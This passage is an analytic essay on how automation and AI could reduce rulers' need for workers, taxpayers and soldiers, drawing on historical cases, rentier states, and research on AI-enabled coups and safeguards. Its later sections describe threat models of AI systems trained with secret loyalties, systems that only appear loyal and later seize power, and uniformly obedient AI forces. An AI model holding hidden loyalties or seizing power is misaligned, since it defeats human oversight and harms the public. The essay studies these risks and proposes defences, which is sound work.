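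In El Salvador, Wood's other case, the poor could gain rights partly because the rich needed less from them, though a guerrilla army also had to fight the government to a stalemate. Coffee growers had long used soldiers and police to control farm workers. During the civil war that began in 1980, coffee output fell by about 16 per cent, while it rose in Guatemala, Honduras and Costa Rica. The richest families moved much of their money into commerce and services, where unemployment was enough to keep workers in line. They could then accept democracy more easily because they relied less on forced labour. Domar similarly argued that owners have less reason to enslave people when free workers are cheap.

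### Egypt, where conscripts gained nothing

Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt for the Ottoman sultan from 1805 to 1848, would have preferred not to rely on Egyptian peasants. According to *The Nation and Its Deserters* (Fahmy 1998), he first sent an expedition to Sudan to capture men for his army. It captured 20,000, of whom only 3,000 survived. In February 1822 he ordered the conscription of about 4,000 peasants from southern Egypt for three years each. Within ten years he had an army of about 130,000. That was probably around 3 per cent of the population, a higher share than the average nineteenth-century great power mobilised in wartime.

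The peasants received no political rights in return. Arabic-speaking soldiers could not normally rise above captain, and Turkish speakers held the senior posts. Even Ottoman prisoners of war could become officers over the men who had captured them. Muhammad Ali compared this arrangement to India, where British officers commanded Indian troops.

Peasants resisted from the start. A revolt broke out in the Nile Delta in 1823, and more than 30,000 people joined a larger one in the south in 1824. Muhammad Ali took a risk by sending new conscripts to their home provinces to fight the rebels. The conscripts obeyed him and crushed the revolt in two weeks, leaving 4,000 casualties. Guangwu, by contrast, had stopped training Chinese peasants because he feared they would join a rebellion.

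After that, men tried to escape service alone or with their families. Some knocked out the front teeth they needed to load a musket, and others put rat poison in their eyes. The government imprisoned many of them for life and conscripted others anyway. A traveller in 1834 described a whole regiment of men who had each lost an eye, a finger or their front teeth. By 1837 some 60,000 soldiers were missing from the army. Fahmy estimates that one conscript in three deserted.

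This resistance won very little. In 1835 Muhammad Ali's son Ibrahim, who commanded the army, advised him to fix the length of service, since the three-year limit had never applied in practice. Muhammad Ali set it at fifteen years and decided to credit every man already serving with only five, so none could leave for another ten.

Rulers needed Egyptian peasants as soldiers and South African workers for their labour, and both groups withheld what was wanted from them. But a South African union could call a strike, say what would end it and send its members back to work. No deserter could promise Muhammad Ali that others would stop deserting if he gave them a say in government. Strikes also cost white business owners money, which gave South African workers allies whom the government could not easily ignore. Being needed therefore seems to give people political leverage when they can organise,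 withhold their labour or service together and make an agreement that others will keep.

The rulers of the early Chinese states also needed peasant soldiers but did not share power with them. Lei notes that when those states began to conscript widely, their rulers were becoming despots. Aristocrats lost the last of their old rights, and everyone else became more equal, at least in name.

### What so few cases cannot show

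In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes shows how easily a small set of examples can mislead. She took three well-known studies based on cases selected by the outcome to be explained, and tested the same arguments on cases selected without regard to that outcome. She reached a different conclusion each time.

The cases in the table share a fall in rulers' need for their subjects rather than a particular outcome, which avoids the worst of this problem. But they are still hand-picked, and probably more dramatic than most. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* describes a related danger in studying a few cases closely, "complexification based on extreme cases". Each row of the table has its own rival explanation, but a larger and more ordinary set of cases might show that a few common causes matter more.

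Eleven rows are also too few to estimate how often people lose their rights. If people lost the vote within ten years in a quarter of all such cases, a random sample of eleven would still have about a 4 per cent chance of containing no example. If the rate were one in ten, the chance would be 31 per cent. The rows are not independent either, since two of them concern the American South.

Another weakness of the five patterns is that this section tested them on the same cases they were drawn from. For a fairer test, researchers could take, for example, every assembly that met in Europe between 1300 and 1800, and record how much income each ruler had from outside his country, how he raised his army, and whether the assembly closed. The studies of oil come closest to this because they include countries without oil, but even their findings conflict.

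No ruler in the table stopped needing all human labour and all human soldiers at once, and a larger sample of history might not include one who did. The Roman Senate still needed soldiers, the Han court still needed taxpayers, and even Gulf rulers still need millions of foreign workers. When rulers replaced people as workers or soldiers, they mostly did so with other people, who still had to be fed and could sometimes run away or, in a few cases, kill a caliph. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, points out that states have relied on their citizens for work, taxes and military service together.

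## AI and rulers' need for workers and taxpayers

AI systems could replace most workers with machines, and a government could then draw its revenue from the firms that own the machines. Several writers on AI expect such a government to treat its people much as the rulers of oil states have. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come to do most valuable work more cheaply than people can.
2. Employers pay less in wages, so governments collect less tax on wages and on what workers buy.
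3. Governments make up the loss by taxing AI firms or owning them.
4. Educating people and keeping them healthy no longer raises tax revenue much, so governments have less reason to do it.
5. People have little labour or money to withhold, so governments have less reason to listen to them.

### The history behind the argument

Ben Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. But he does not count how many such trends lasted, so these examples show only that democracy could recede.

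Garfinkel also offers an economic explanation, based on work by Acemoglu and Robinson, for why industry made the rich more willing to accept democracy. In farming societies the rich owned land, which voters could easily divide up. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Factory owners also gain from tax-funded schools, because they need educated workers, and they have more to lose from the unrest that refusing democracy could cause.

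Automation could take away workers' power to strike and the productivity that factory owners gain from schooling. If many people lived on welfare and a few lived on investments, voters would have good reason to demand radical redistribution. The rich would then have more to lose from democracy while depending less on the people who want it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays, relies mainly on rentier states as evidence. It compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that oil-rich rulers provide welfare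 when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan had fought against a long rebellion in the 1970s. He did not share power, though, so the comparison provides evidence about welfare but little about political rights.

Drago and Laine also use much older cases. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and economic inequality fell. China fits this pattern poorly, because its rulers became despots as mass infantry replaced chariots.

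In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues draw on Tilly and Levi's work on taxation and add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships invested in education and gave way to democracy about two generations later. Both countries also had large protest movements and relied on American protection, so it is hard to say how much education mattered. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without anyone planning it, because governments and firms that keep people in jobs AI does better will fall behind those that do not. Even leaders who value the public's voice would then be under pressure to rely less on the public.

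Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracy arose and has lasted, and concluded that automation threatens most of the causes. He concentrated on causes that automation is likely to affect, which made this conclusion more likely. He also doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, and Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad led governments to extend the vote.

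These four works rely on many of the same theories, so they are not independent tests. The theories also mostly explain how people gained rights. Taking away existing rights is different because parties, courts and officials by then depend on the same institutions.

### A budget after half of wages are gone

The British government collected about £1,140 billion in 2024–25. Roughly 36% came from taxes on pay and 20% from taxes on consumption. The country's total pay bill was about 1.25 times government revenue.

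Suppose half of that pay, about £62, goes to AI firms instead. For simplicity, assume that the firms keep all of it as profit and that nothing else changes. Taxes on pay fall by £18. Households have roughly 30 per cent less to spend, so taxes on consumption fall by £6.

| Source of revenue | Now | AI firms pay no tax on the £62 | They pay 25% | They pay 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on pay | £36 | £18 | £18 | £18 |
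| Taxes on consumption | £20 | £14 | £14 | £14 |
| Tax on the AI firms' £62 | – | £0 | £16 | £24 |
| Everything else | £44 | £44 | £44 | £44 |
| Total | £100 | £76 | £92 | £100 |

At 25 per cent, Britain's main rate of corporation tax would recover two-thirds of the loss. A rate of 38 per cent would recover all of it, but taxes on pay and consumption would then supply £32 of every £100 of revenue instead of £56. In the earlier worked example's terms, the AI income is a replacement rather than a windfall.

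Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. They put oil at about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By that measure, Britain would not have reached Norway's position even after losing half its wages.

The real result would depend on things the example leaves out. AI firms have to pay for chips and electricity, and people who lose their jobs claim benefits. But AI could also make the economy grow, so that a lower tax rate would raise the same money.

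*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) includes growth in a model of the European Union. Governments there tax wages more heavily than profits, so they lose revenue when income shifts from wages to profits. At rates of 35 and 20 per cent, for example, they would lose €1.50 for every €10 that shifted. In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but the deficit widens by nearly 1 per cent of the economy if public services grow as much as people want.

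That would be growth of 11.3 per cent. Governments could expand services by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit. If they kept services at their current level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 per cent of the economy. AI would therefore not force governments to cut services, though they would have a financial reason to hold services below what voters want. People also remain valuable workers in this model, and their wages rise.

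Governments would be worse off if foreigners owned the machines, because income paid abroad can escape taxes on both consumption and profits. A country without its own AI firms might lose tax revenue from wages and gain little to replace it. Its government would then depend more on the remaining taxpayers, so step 3 of the argument would fail there. The argument applies best to the few countries where AI firms make and keep their profits, above all the United States and China.

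### Is AI like oil?

Like oil, AI requires huge investments, employs few workers and has few owners. Drago and Laine expect it to do more harm than oil because it will not run out and will keep improving. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries before their oil is gone, but a state that got its income from AI would have no such reason. AI could also replace officials and soldiers, whom oil states still have to hire.

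However, AI profits are easier to move than an oil field. Norway can tax oil companies heavily because the oil is in its waters. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that tax takes about a third of the cost of employing a worker, but much less when an AI agent does the job and the value becomes profit, which a firm may be able to hold abroad, out of the government's reach.

This would not necessarily help ordinary people, since their elected representatives could not tax the income either. Von Knebel cites the political scientist Carles Boix, who argued that movable wealth made democracy safer for the rich by limiting how much voters could tax them. If so, the owners of AI firms might have little reason to oppose elections, and people could keep the vote but be unable to use it to get much of the AI income.

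Data centres are harder to move than profits, and they depend on long supply chains. Most advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan, TSMC, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip engineers, power workers and the governments of a few small countries could therefore interrupt the income from AI. But this leverage belongs to small groups, who may use it only for themselves, and the workers among them will lose it if AI and robots can do their jobs.

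Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while many of the companies that buy from AI firms sell to households. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy, so a collapse in wages would also hurt the firms that caused it. Drago and Laine reply that production could shift towards what governments, companies and the rich want, such as control of territory or a colony on Mars. That is possible, but firms that sell to the public would have good reason to support payments to their customers.

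Who receives the income also matters, as Andersen and Ross argued about oil. AI income now goes mainly to private firms. If that continues, governments will have to bargain with those firms, which would gain much of the leverage that taxpayers lost. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to acquire economic power that only states have had. Tan's early account of Rome describes a similar danger from its richest nobles.

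### People who already have the vote

Voters in democracies already have the power to tax AI firms, as Norwegians have taxed oil companies. Drago and Laine partly accept this objection, citing Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that the others may not have time to become so.

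When *The Intelligence Curse* was presented on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to show the effect of institutions. Its authors replied by quoting the sociologist Miguel Centeno's work on nineteenth-century Latin America. Peru's government earned so much from guano, seabird droppings sold as fertiliser, that it abolished a tax on the poor in 1855 and neglected the rest of its tax system. By 1900 Chile was getting half its revenue from nitrate and iodine.

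Chile fits the theory less well than Peru. In the civil war of 1891, its Congress seized the ports that exported nitrate and defeated the president. Congress then dominated the government for the next three decades. It represented a small elite, but the nitrate money strengthened it because it had captured the ports.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while losing their effect. Politicians might rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, and would lose less by ignoring people who contributed little. The Hessian diet survived a similar loss of influence. However, politicians in a democracy also need votes to defeat one another, as Roman nobles did long after the war tax ended.

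Another LessWrong reader thought the economic danger was too slow to deserve priority, and expected people to lose control sooner through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier when the public has no economic role. The historical cases mostly support the reader on speed, because decades often passed before people lost a right. But Kuwait's suspension of parliament, which oil income probably made easier, partly supports the authors.

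### How far the change has gone

AI's effect on society may lag well behind its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. Two of them made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider existing institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. If they are right about the pace, voters and legislatures have more time to respond. But slow change can be hard to resist, because nobody can point to the moment when it becomes dangerous.

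Workers still receive most of the income that, according to this argument, they will lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* puts their share of American output at about 60 per cent and describes it as remarkably stable for more than a century. An official measure of workers' share in non-farm businesses fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but most of its recent decline came between 2000 and the early 2010s, before modern AI.

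Some evidence suggests that AI lowers the labour share. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) studied European regions from 2000 onwards and estimated that AI innovation had reduced it by between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 per cent. Halving wages, as in the British example, would mean a fall of 26 points, more than eighty times the larger estimate. Their figures mostly reflect years before today's AI systems, so they are a poor guide to future effects.

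The signs of harm are clearer among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may explain part of the difference, although the researchers tried to allow for these.

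Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, wrote in September that AI's economic effects had so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They blame slow adoption and the time companies take to reorganise, and think a massive change may still come soon. Governments in rich countries still depend on taxing people's work and spending. The evidence on wages and jobs therefore supports the beginning of step 1 and, at most, a small part of step 2.

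### Proposals that pay people and proposals that give them leverage

A guaranteed income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, would protect people from poverty but give them nothing they could withhold from the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could give the state leverage over its citizens, because they would depend on the state for their income. Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship show how much a government can take away from people who depend on it.

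Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet basic needs. Such a requirement depends on courts and voters to enforce it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Alaskans could still vote against politicians who reduced it, but they already had that power before the dividend.

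Growiec and colleagues compare proposals by their effect on inequality. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots become the scarce input because software is easy to copy, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100 per cent. Only policies that spread this income, such as a basic income funded by capital taxes, would then reduce inequality for long. But a government that drew most of its revenue from a few owners would have more reason to listen to them than to the people receiving the basic income.

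Taxing companies' use of AI could preserve some of workers' leverage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses such a tax, which would replace some of the lost payroll tax and make replacing people slightly more expensive. The colonial deficiency laws worked similarly, and many planters simply paid the fine. Kulveit and colleagues consider such measures stopgaps, because firms will try harder to avoid them as AI becomes more valuable, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that do not.

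Public ownership could give people either payments or leverage, depending on who controls the shares. Drago and Laine propose a sovereign wealth fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and have to pay part of its income to citizens. Norway's parliament controls the country's oil fund, whereas Kuwait's fund has helped the ruling family do without taxpayers.

Growiec and colleagues also favour universal basic capital, which would give each person productive assets. People with voting shares could help decide how AI firms behave if they voted together, but they might also sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings. A ban on sales would prevent this, though a government that controlled the courts could still confiscate the shares.

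Drago and Laine want to keep people needed for as long as possible. They want developers to build tools that depend on human judgement, and eventually AI agents that each work for one person, using knowledge that the person controls. The state would tax that person's income, so it would still have a reason to want citizens to prosper. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. These measures could preserve people's leverage if their knowledge remained valuable and they could refuse to share it. But if AI could do the same work without them, a government could take over the computers and lose nothing. Drago and Laine admit that making people more productive will not keep them needed for ever.

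While people still have leverage, they can also use it to win rights that may outlast it. Black South African workers helped win the vote by striking when the gold mines employed about half a million people. By the early 2020s the mines employed fewer than 100,000, and about a third of the country's workforce was unemployed, but Black South Africans still had the vote.

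## AI and rulers' need for soldiers, police and officials

A government that drew most of its revenue from AI firms could ignore its taxpayers, but it would still need soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders. They can refuse, and rulers with plenty of money have fallen when they did. The Shah of Iran had a large income from oil, but in February 1979 his generals declared the army neutral, and the last government he had appointed fell the same day. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, rulers could use them in place of people who can refuse.

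### When soldiers and officials refuse

In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the Philippines, declared that he had won a presidential election, although independent monitors disagreed. The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), describe what followed. A group of officers plotting against Marcos barricaded themselves in two military camps with the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, after Marcos discovered the plot. A senior general, Fidel Ramos, joined them. The archbishop of Manila asked the public to protect the mutineers, and hundreds of thousands of unarmed people, including nuns and priests, stood between them and Marcos's tanks. The tanks turned back, soldiers across the country mutinied, and American helicopters flew Marcos out of the palace on 25 February.

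American pressure also mattered, because Marcos agreed to leave only after the United States made clear that it would stop supporting him. But if the tank crews had driven into the crowd, he might have crushed the mutiny before then. In Burma two years later, soldiers fired on crowds demanding an end to military rule. They killed more than 1,000 people in three days, and the dictatorship survived.

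A single refusal rarely stops a ruler, who can usually find someone else to carry out the order. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused, but the next official in line dismissed him. The refusals still hurt Nixon, because they showed the public how far he was willing to go, and he resigned within ten months.

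### Figures on defection

Stephan and Chenoweth collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. They recorded a defection only when security forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale. Defections occurred in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. They estimated that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

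The figure of 46 is a multiplier on the odds of success against failure. A campaign with a one in five chance of succeeding has odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 46 makes them 46 to four, or a 92 per cent chance.

This estimate comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, and the data do not show whether the defections or the government's collapse came first. Soldiers may abandon a ruler because they see that he is about to fall. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in several of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials withdrew their support but the security forces did not.

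Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, argued that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results, and that reasonable changes to its statistical models removed the advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, so it matters less for the claim that a ruler is in danger when his soldiers stop obeying, which the Philippine case supports without statistics.

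Soldiers can also resist without mutinying. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates found in *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent conflicts. Police and officials can also obstruct orders without risking a court martial, for example by arriving late or losing a file.

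Rulers have tried to prevent disloyalty by dividing their forces, promoting relatives and recruiting outsiders, but these measures may fail when rulers most need them. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that large defections during protests were more likely where rulers had used many such methods to protect themselves from their own troops.

### How AI could remove the check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. At present even a dictator has to keep the support of many people, which spreads power through society. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They describe three dangers:

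- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could insist that military or government AI systems put his orders first, so that he no longer had to persuade anyone to obey.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who controlled an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him while they appeared to serve the public. Those systems might then help to build later ones with the same hidden loyalty.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain an advantage that nobody else could match.

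A leader might not plan this from the start. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival country is arming. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might therefore obey an illegal order. They could also be easier to deceive than human soldiers, who have their own knowledge of recent events.

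Using copies of one AI system could also make it less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order. If 20 officers each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing and decide separately, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. If a ruler instead gives the order to 20 copies of an AI system that has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing but always makes the same decision, the chance that any copy refuses is only 10 per cent.

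| | Chance that all 20 obey | Chance that all 20 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers deciding separately | 12% | almost zero |
| Copies of one AI system | 90% | 10% |

The ruler will probably meet at least one refusal among human officers, which may encourage others, but he will probably meet none among the copies. AI could also strengthen the check, because if developers made the system very likely to refuse, the whole force would refuse together. But anyone who secretly altered that system could remove the check everywhere at once.

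The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from military history. In the standard account it presents, armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies, and guns later gave power back to large numbers of ordinary men. Drones and robots may now let a state be militarily strong without popular support. Robot soldiers might follow orders that people would reject, and surveillance could make dissenters easy to find. Governments could then ignore mass protests, although individual hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt the state. Von Knebel also thinks that military automation would make elites less dependent on citizen armies, but he considers it a smaller threat to democracy than automating work.

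The essay's history is open to doubt. One reader pointed out that pikes, longbows and guns ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most countries became democratic. Egypt's conscripts also had muskets but gained nothing. Another reader argued that democracy depends on soldiers who are skilled and organised enough to make demands, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens, and a third added the rowers of Athenian warships. This version better fits the contrast between Egypt's deserters and South Africa's unions. Robot soldiers are just as worrying under this version, since they would replace skilled and unskilled soldiers alike.

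### Obedient tools or new guards

Soldiers can turn on their ruler, as the Turkish guards at Samarra did when they killed a caliph. Spanish silver and Gulf oil posed no such danger to the rulers who owned them, and neither would AI forces if they had no aims beyond following orders. A ruler with such forces would be safer from his own troops than any sultan with slave soldiers. The AI forces would need electricity, spare parts and new software, but they would have no reason to seek estates for their children or install a ruler who owed them favours.

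However, developers cannot yet reliably tell what aims an AI system has acquired in training. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could stage a successful coup with systems that only appeared loyal, and that these systems might later seize power for themselves. The new ruler would have few defences, because he would have replaced the people who could have stopped the systems.

Power could also pass to the people who build and maintain the systems. Machiavelli's example of Francesco Sforza, the mercenary who made himself Duke of Milan, may be a closer comparison than the Turkish guards. A company that could change its systems' behaviour after selling them to a government would have some of Sforza's leverage, especially if the government could not inspect the changes or find another supplier.

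A ruler therefore has strong reasons to test whether AI forces will obey him. These tests would not protect his subjects, because the more reliably the forces obeyed him, the less he would need anyone else's consent.

### Do armies still need people?

Machines have not yet replaced soldiers. Ukraine uses drones on a huge scale but is still short of infantry, and people still build, repair, supply and often operate the drones.

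Governing a hostile population may be harder to automate than winning a battle. In the comments on the essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader argued that robots cannot persuade people that a government is legitimate, and that a government can get little out of a modern economy without people's cooperation. Protesters can make a government treat its own cities like occupied territory, which takes large numbers of police and soldiers. The essay itself accepts that cheap local resistance did serious harm to American forces in the Middle East.

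Others replied that a ruler might not need the population's cooperation if robots ran his mines and factories. The first reader thought that no number of robots could protect those sites from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people who lived there. They therefore disagreed partly about how ruthless the ruler would be. Highland landlords were willing to evict thousands of tenants, but they were not trying to kill them.

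The number of people in an army is also a poor guide to the risk of a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Automated units could therefore raise the risk of a coup long before a government could fight a war or police a country without people.

### Could cheap weapons help citizens?

Guns eventually spread to ordinary people, and cheap drones might too. A reader of the LessWrong essay thought the outcome would depend on whether a young engineer with a drone or an executive with a very expensive AI model mattered more in war. States will have to win the loyalty of a large group of young men if they need many skilled drone operators, but governments may need only the executives and several thousand engineers if a few companies' AI models determine who wins wars.

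But leverage that comes only from fear has serious drawbacks. An attack by a few people can frighten the public into supporting harsher policing, and a government may respond with more surveillance. Like Muhammad Ali's deserters, scattered attackers also cannot bargain for everyone else. The Philippine crowd succeeded partly because it was unarmed, which made it easier for soldiers to hold their fire, but automated forces might not respond the same way.

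### Could AI systems refuse illegal orders?

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Fear of a court martial or hope of promotion would not influence these systems, so they might refuse more reliably than people do. Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure to make military AI follow the law, because many people will scrutinise it.

They also explain why this may be difficult. In a constitutional crisis, a president, a court and a legislature may each claim that the law supports them. The system may lack the information to determine which of them is right, and people could give it false information. A leader could also have the system retrained or replace it with a more obedient one.

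An army that judges for itself which government is legitimate could also be dangerous. Many generals have justified coups as a defence of the constitution. Systems designed to stop working when the law is seriously in dispute would probably be safer than systems that take a side. But stopping can also decide a conflict. If automated forces stood down while a president's loyal human guards marched on the legislature, they would in effect help the president.

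### Autonomous weapons and the United Nations

Countries meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed to work out a possible deal on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Activists say armed drones that choose their own targets have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

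Even a binding agreement might do little to protect people from their own government. The convention covers wars between states and, for countries that have accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. It does not apply to riots or ordinary policing, where a ruler would first want forces that could not refuse orders. National laws would have to cover those situations.

### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

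The United States is trying to get drones and robots into its forces faster. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon intends to propose a commander to the president by 7 January.

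The plan is meant for fighting foreign enemies and still relies on people. Under the same memo, the armed services must set up careers in robotics. But a single headquarters for autonomous weapons could make it easier for one person to control many of them, which Davidson and colleagues want governments to prevent.

Congress has some influence because a new command of this kind needs a law. However, the memo says that if Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. Congress may therefore have less influence if it does not act before the command is running.

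### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse a government. Anthropic sold its Claude AI models to the Pentagon under contracts that banned their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, describes the dispute that followed. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that, within three days, the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

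A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found that a parallel decision, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

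Both the government and Anthropic had reasonable worries. A government that relies on a company's AI in war could be in trouble if the company changed or withdrew it, and voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons may not cover what AI makes possible. The company's refusal had the same weakness as the attorney general's in 1973, because the government could look for someone more willing.

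### Safeguards

A legal duty on AI systems to obey the law would be most useful against an openly illegal coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to include this duty in the documents that define how their models should behave. They also want independent experts to test whether the models follow these rules and to check for secret loyalties. But rulers have often taken away rights by changing the law. AI police who followed the law perfectly would have enforced the voting rules that southern states adopted after 1890. Human officials have sometimes softened bad laws by enforcing them half-heartedly, which AI systems with a strict duty to obey the law would not be allowed to do.

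Governments could also require a person to authorise each use of force. This would preserve some chance of refusal, but how much would depend on how many people have to agree and who chooses them. One loyal officer approving the actions of a thousand drones is a much weaker check than a thousand soldiers. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch a missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A similar rule for drones would stop a rogue operator but would not restrain the commander-in-chief.

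Sharing control among institutions deals with that problem more directly. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, which would make it less likely that all the systems share the same flaw or secret loyalty. They also recommend that governments ensure no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and they want legislatures to have enough technical expertise to oversee the developers.

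After 1689, Britain's Parliament controlled the army by authorising military discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep asking for its consent. A legislature could authorise automated forces for short periods in the same way, and the systems could be designed to stop accepting orders when the authorisation ran out. That would work only if the government could not override the shutdown and the legislature was independent enough to refuse renewal. In wartime, an enemy might also try to trigger the shutdown.

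Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. They think some would be harder to remove, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically, although Anthropic's experience shows that a government may drop the supplier. They also argue that leaders have a reason to accept limits now, because none can be sure who will control these systems later. Legislatures have another advantage for now, because a leader who defied them would still need soldiers and officials to cooperate.
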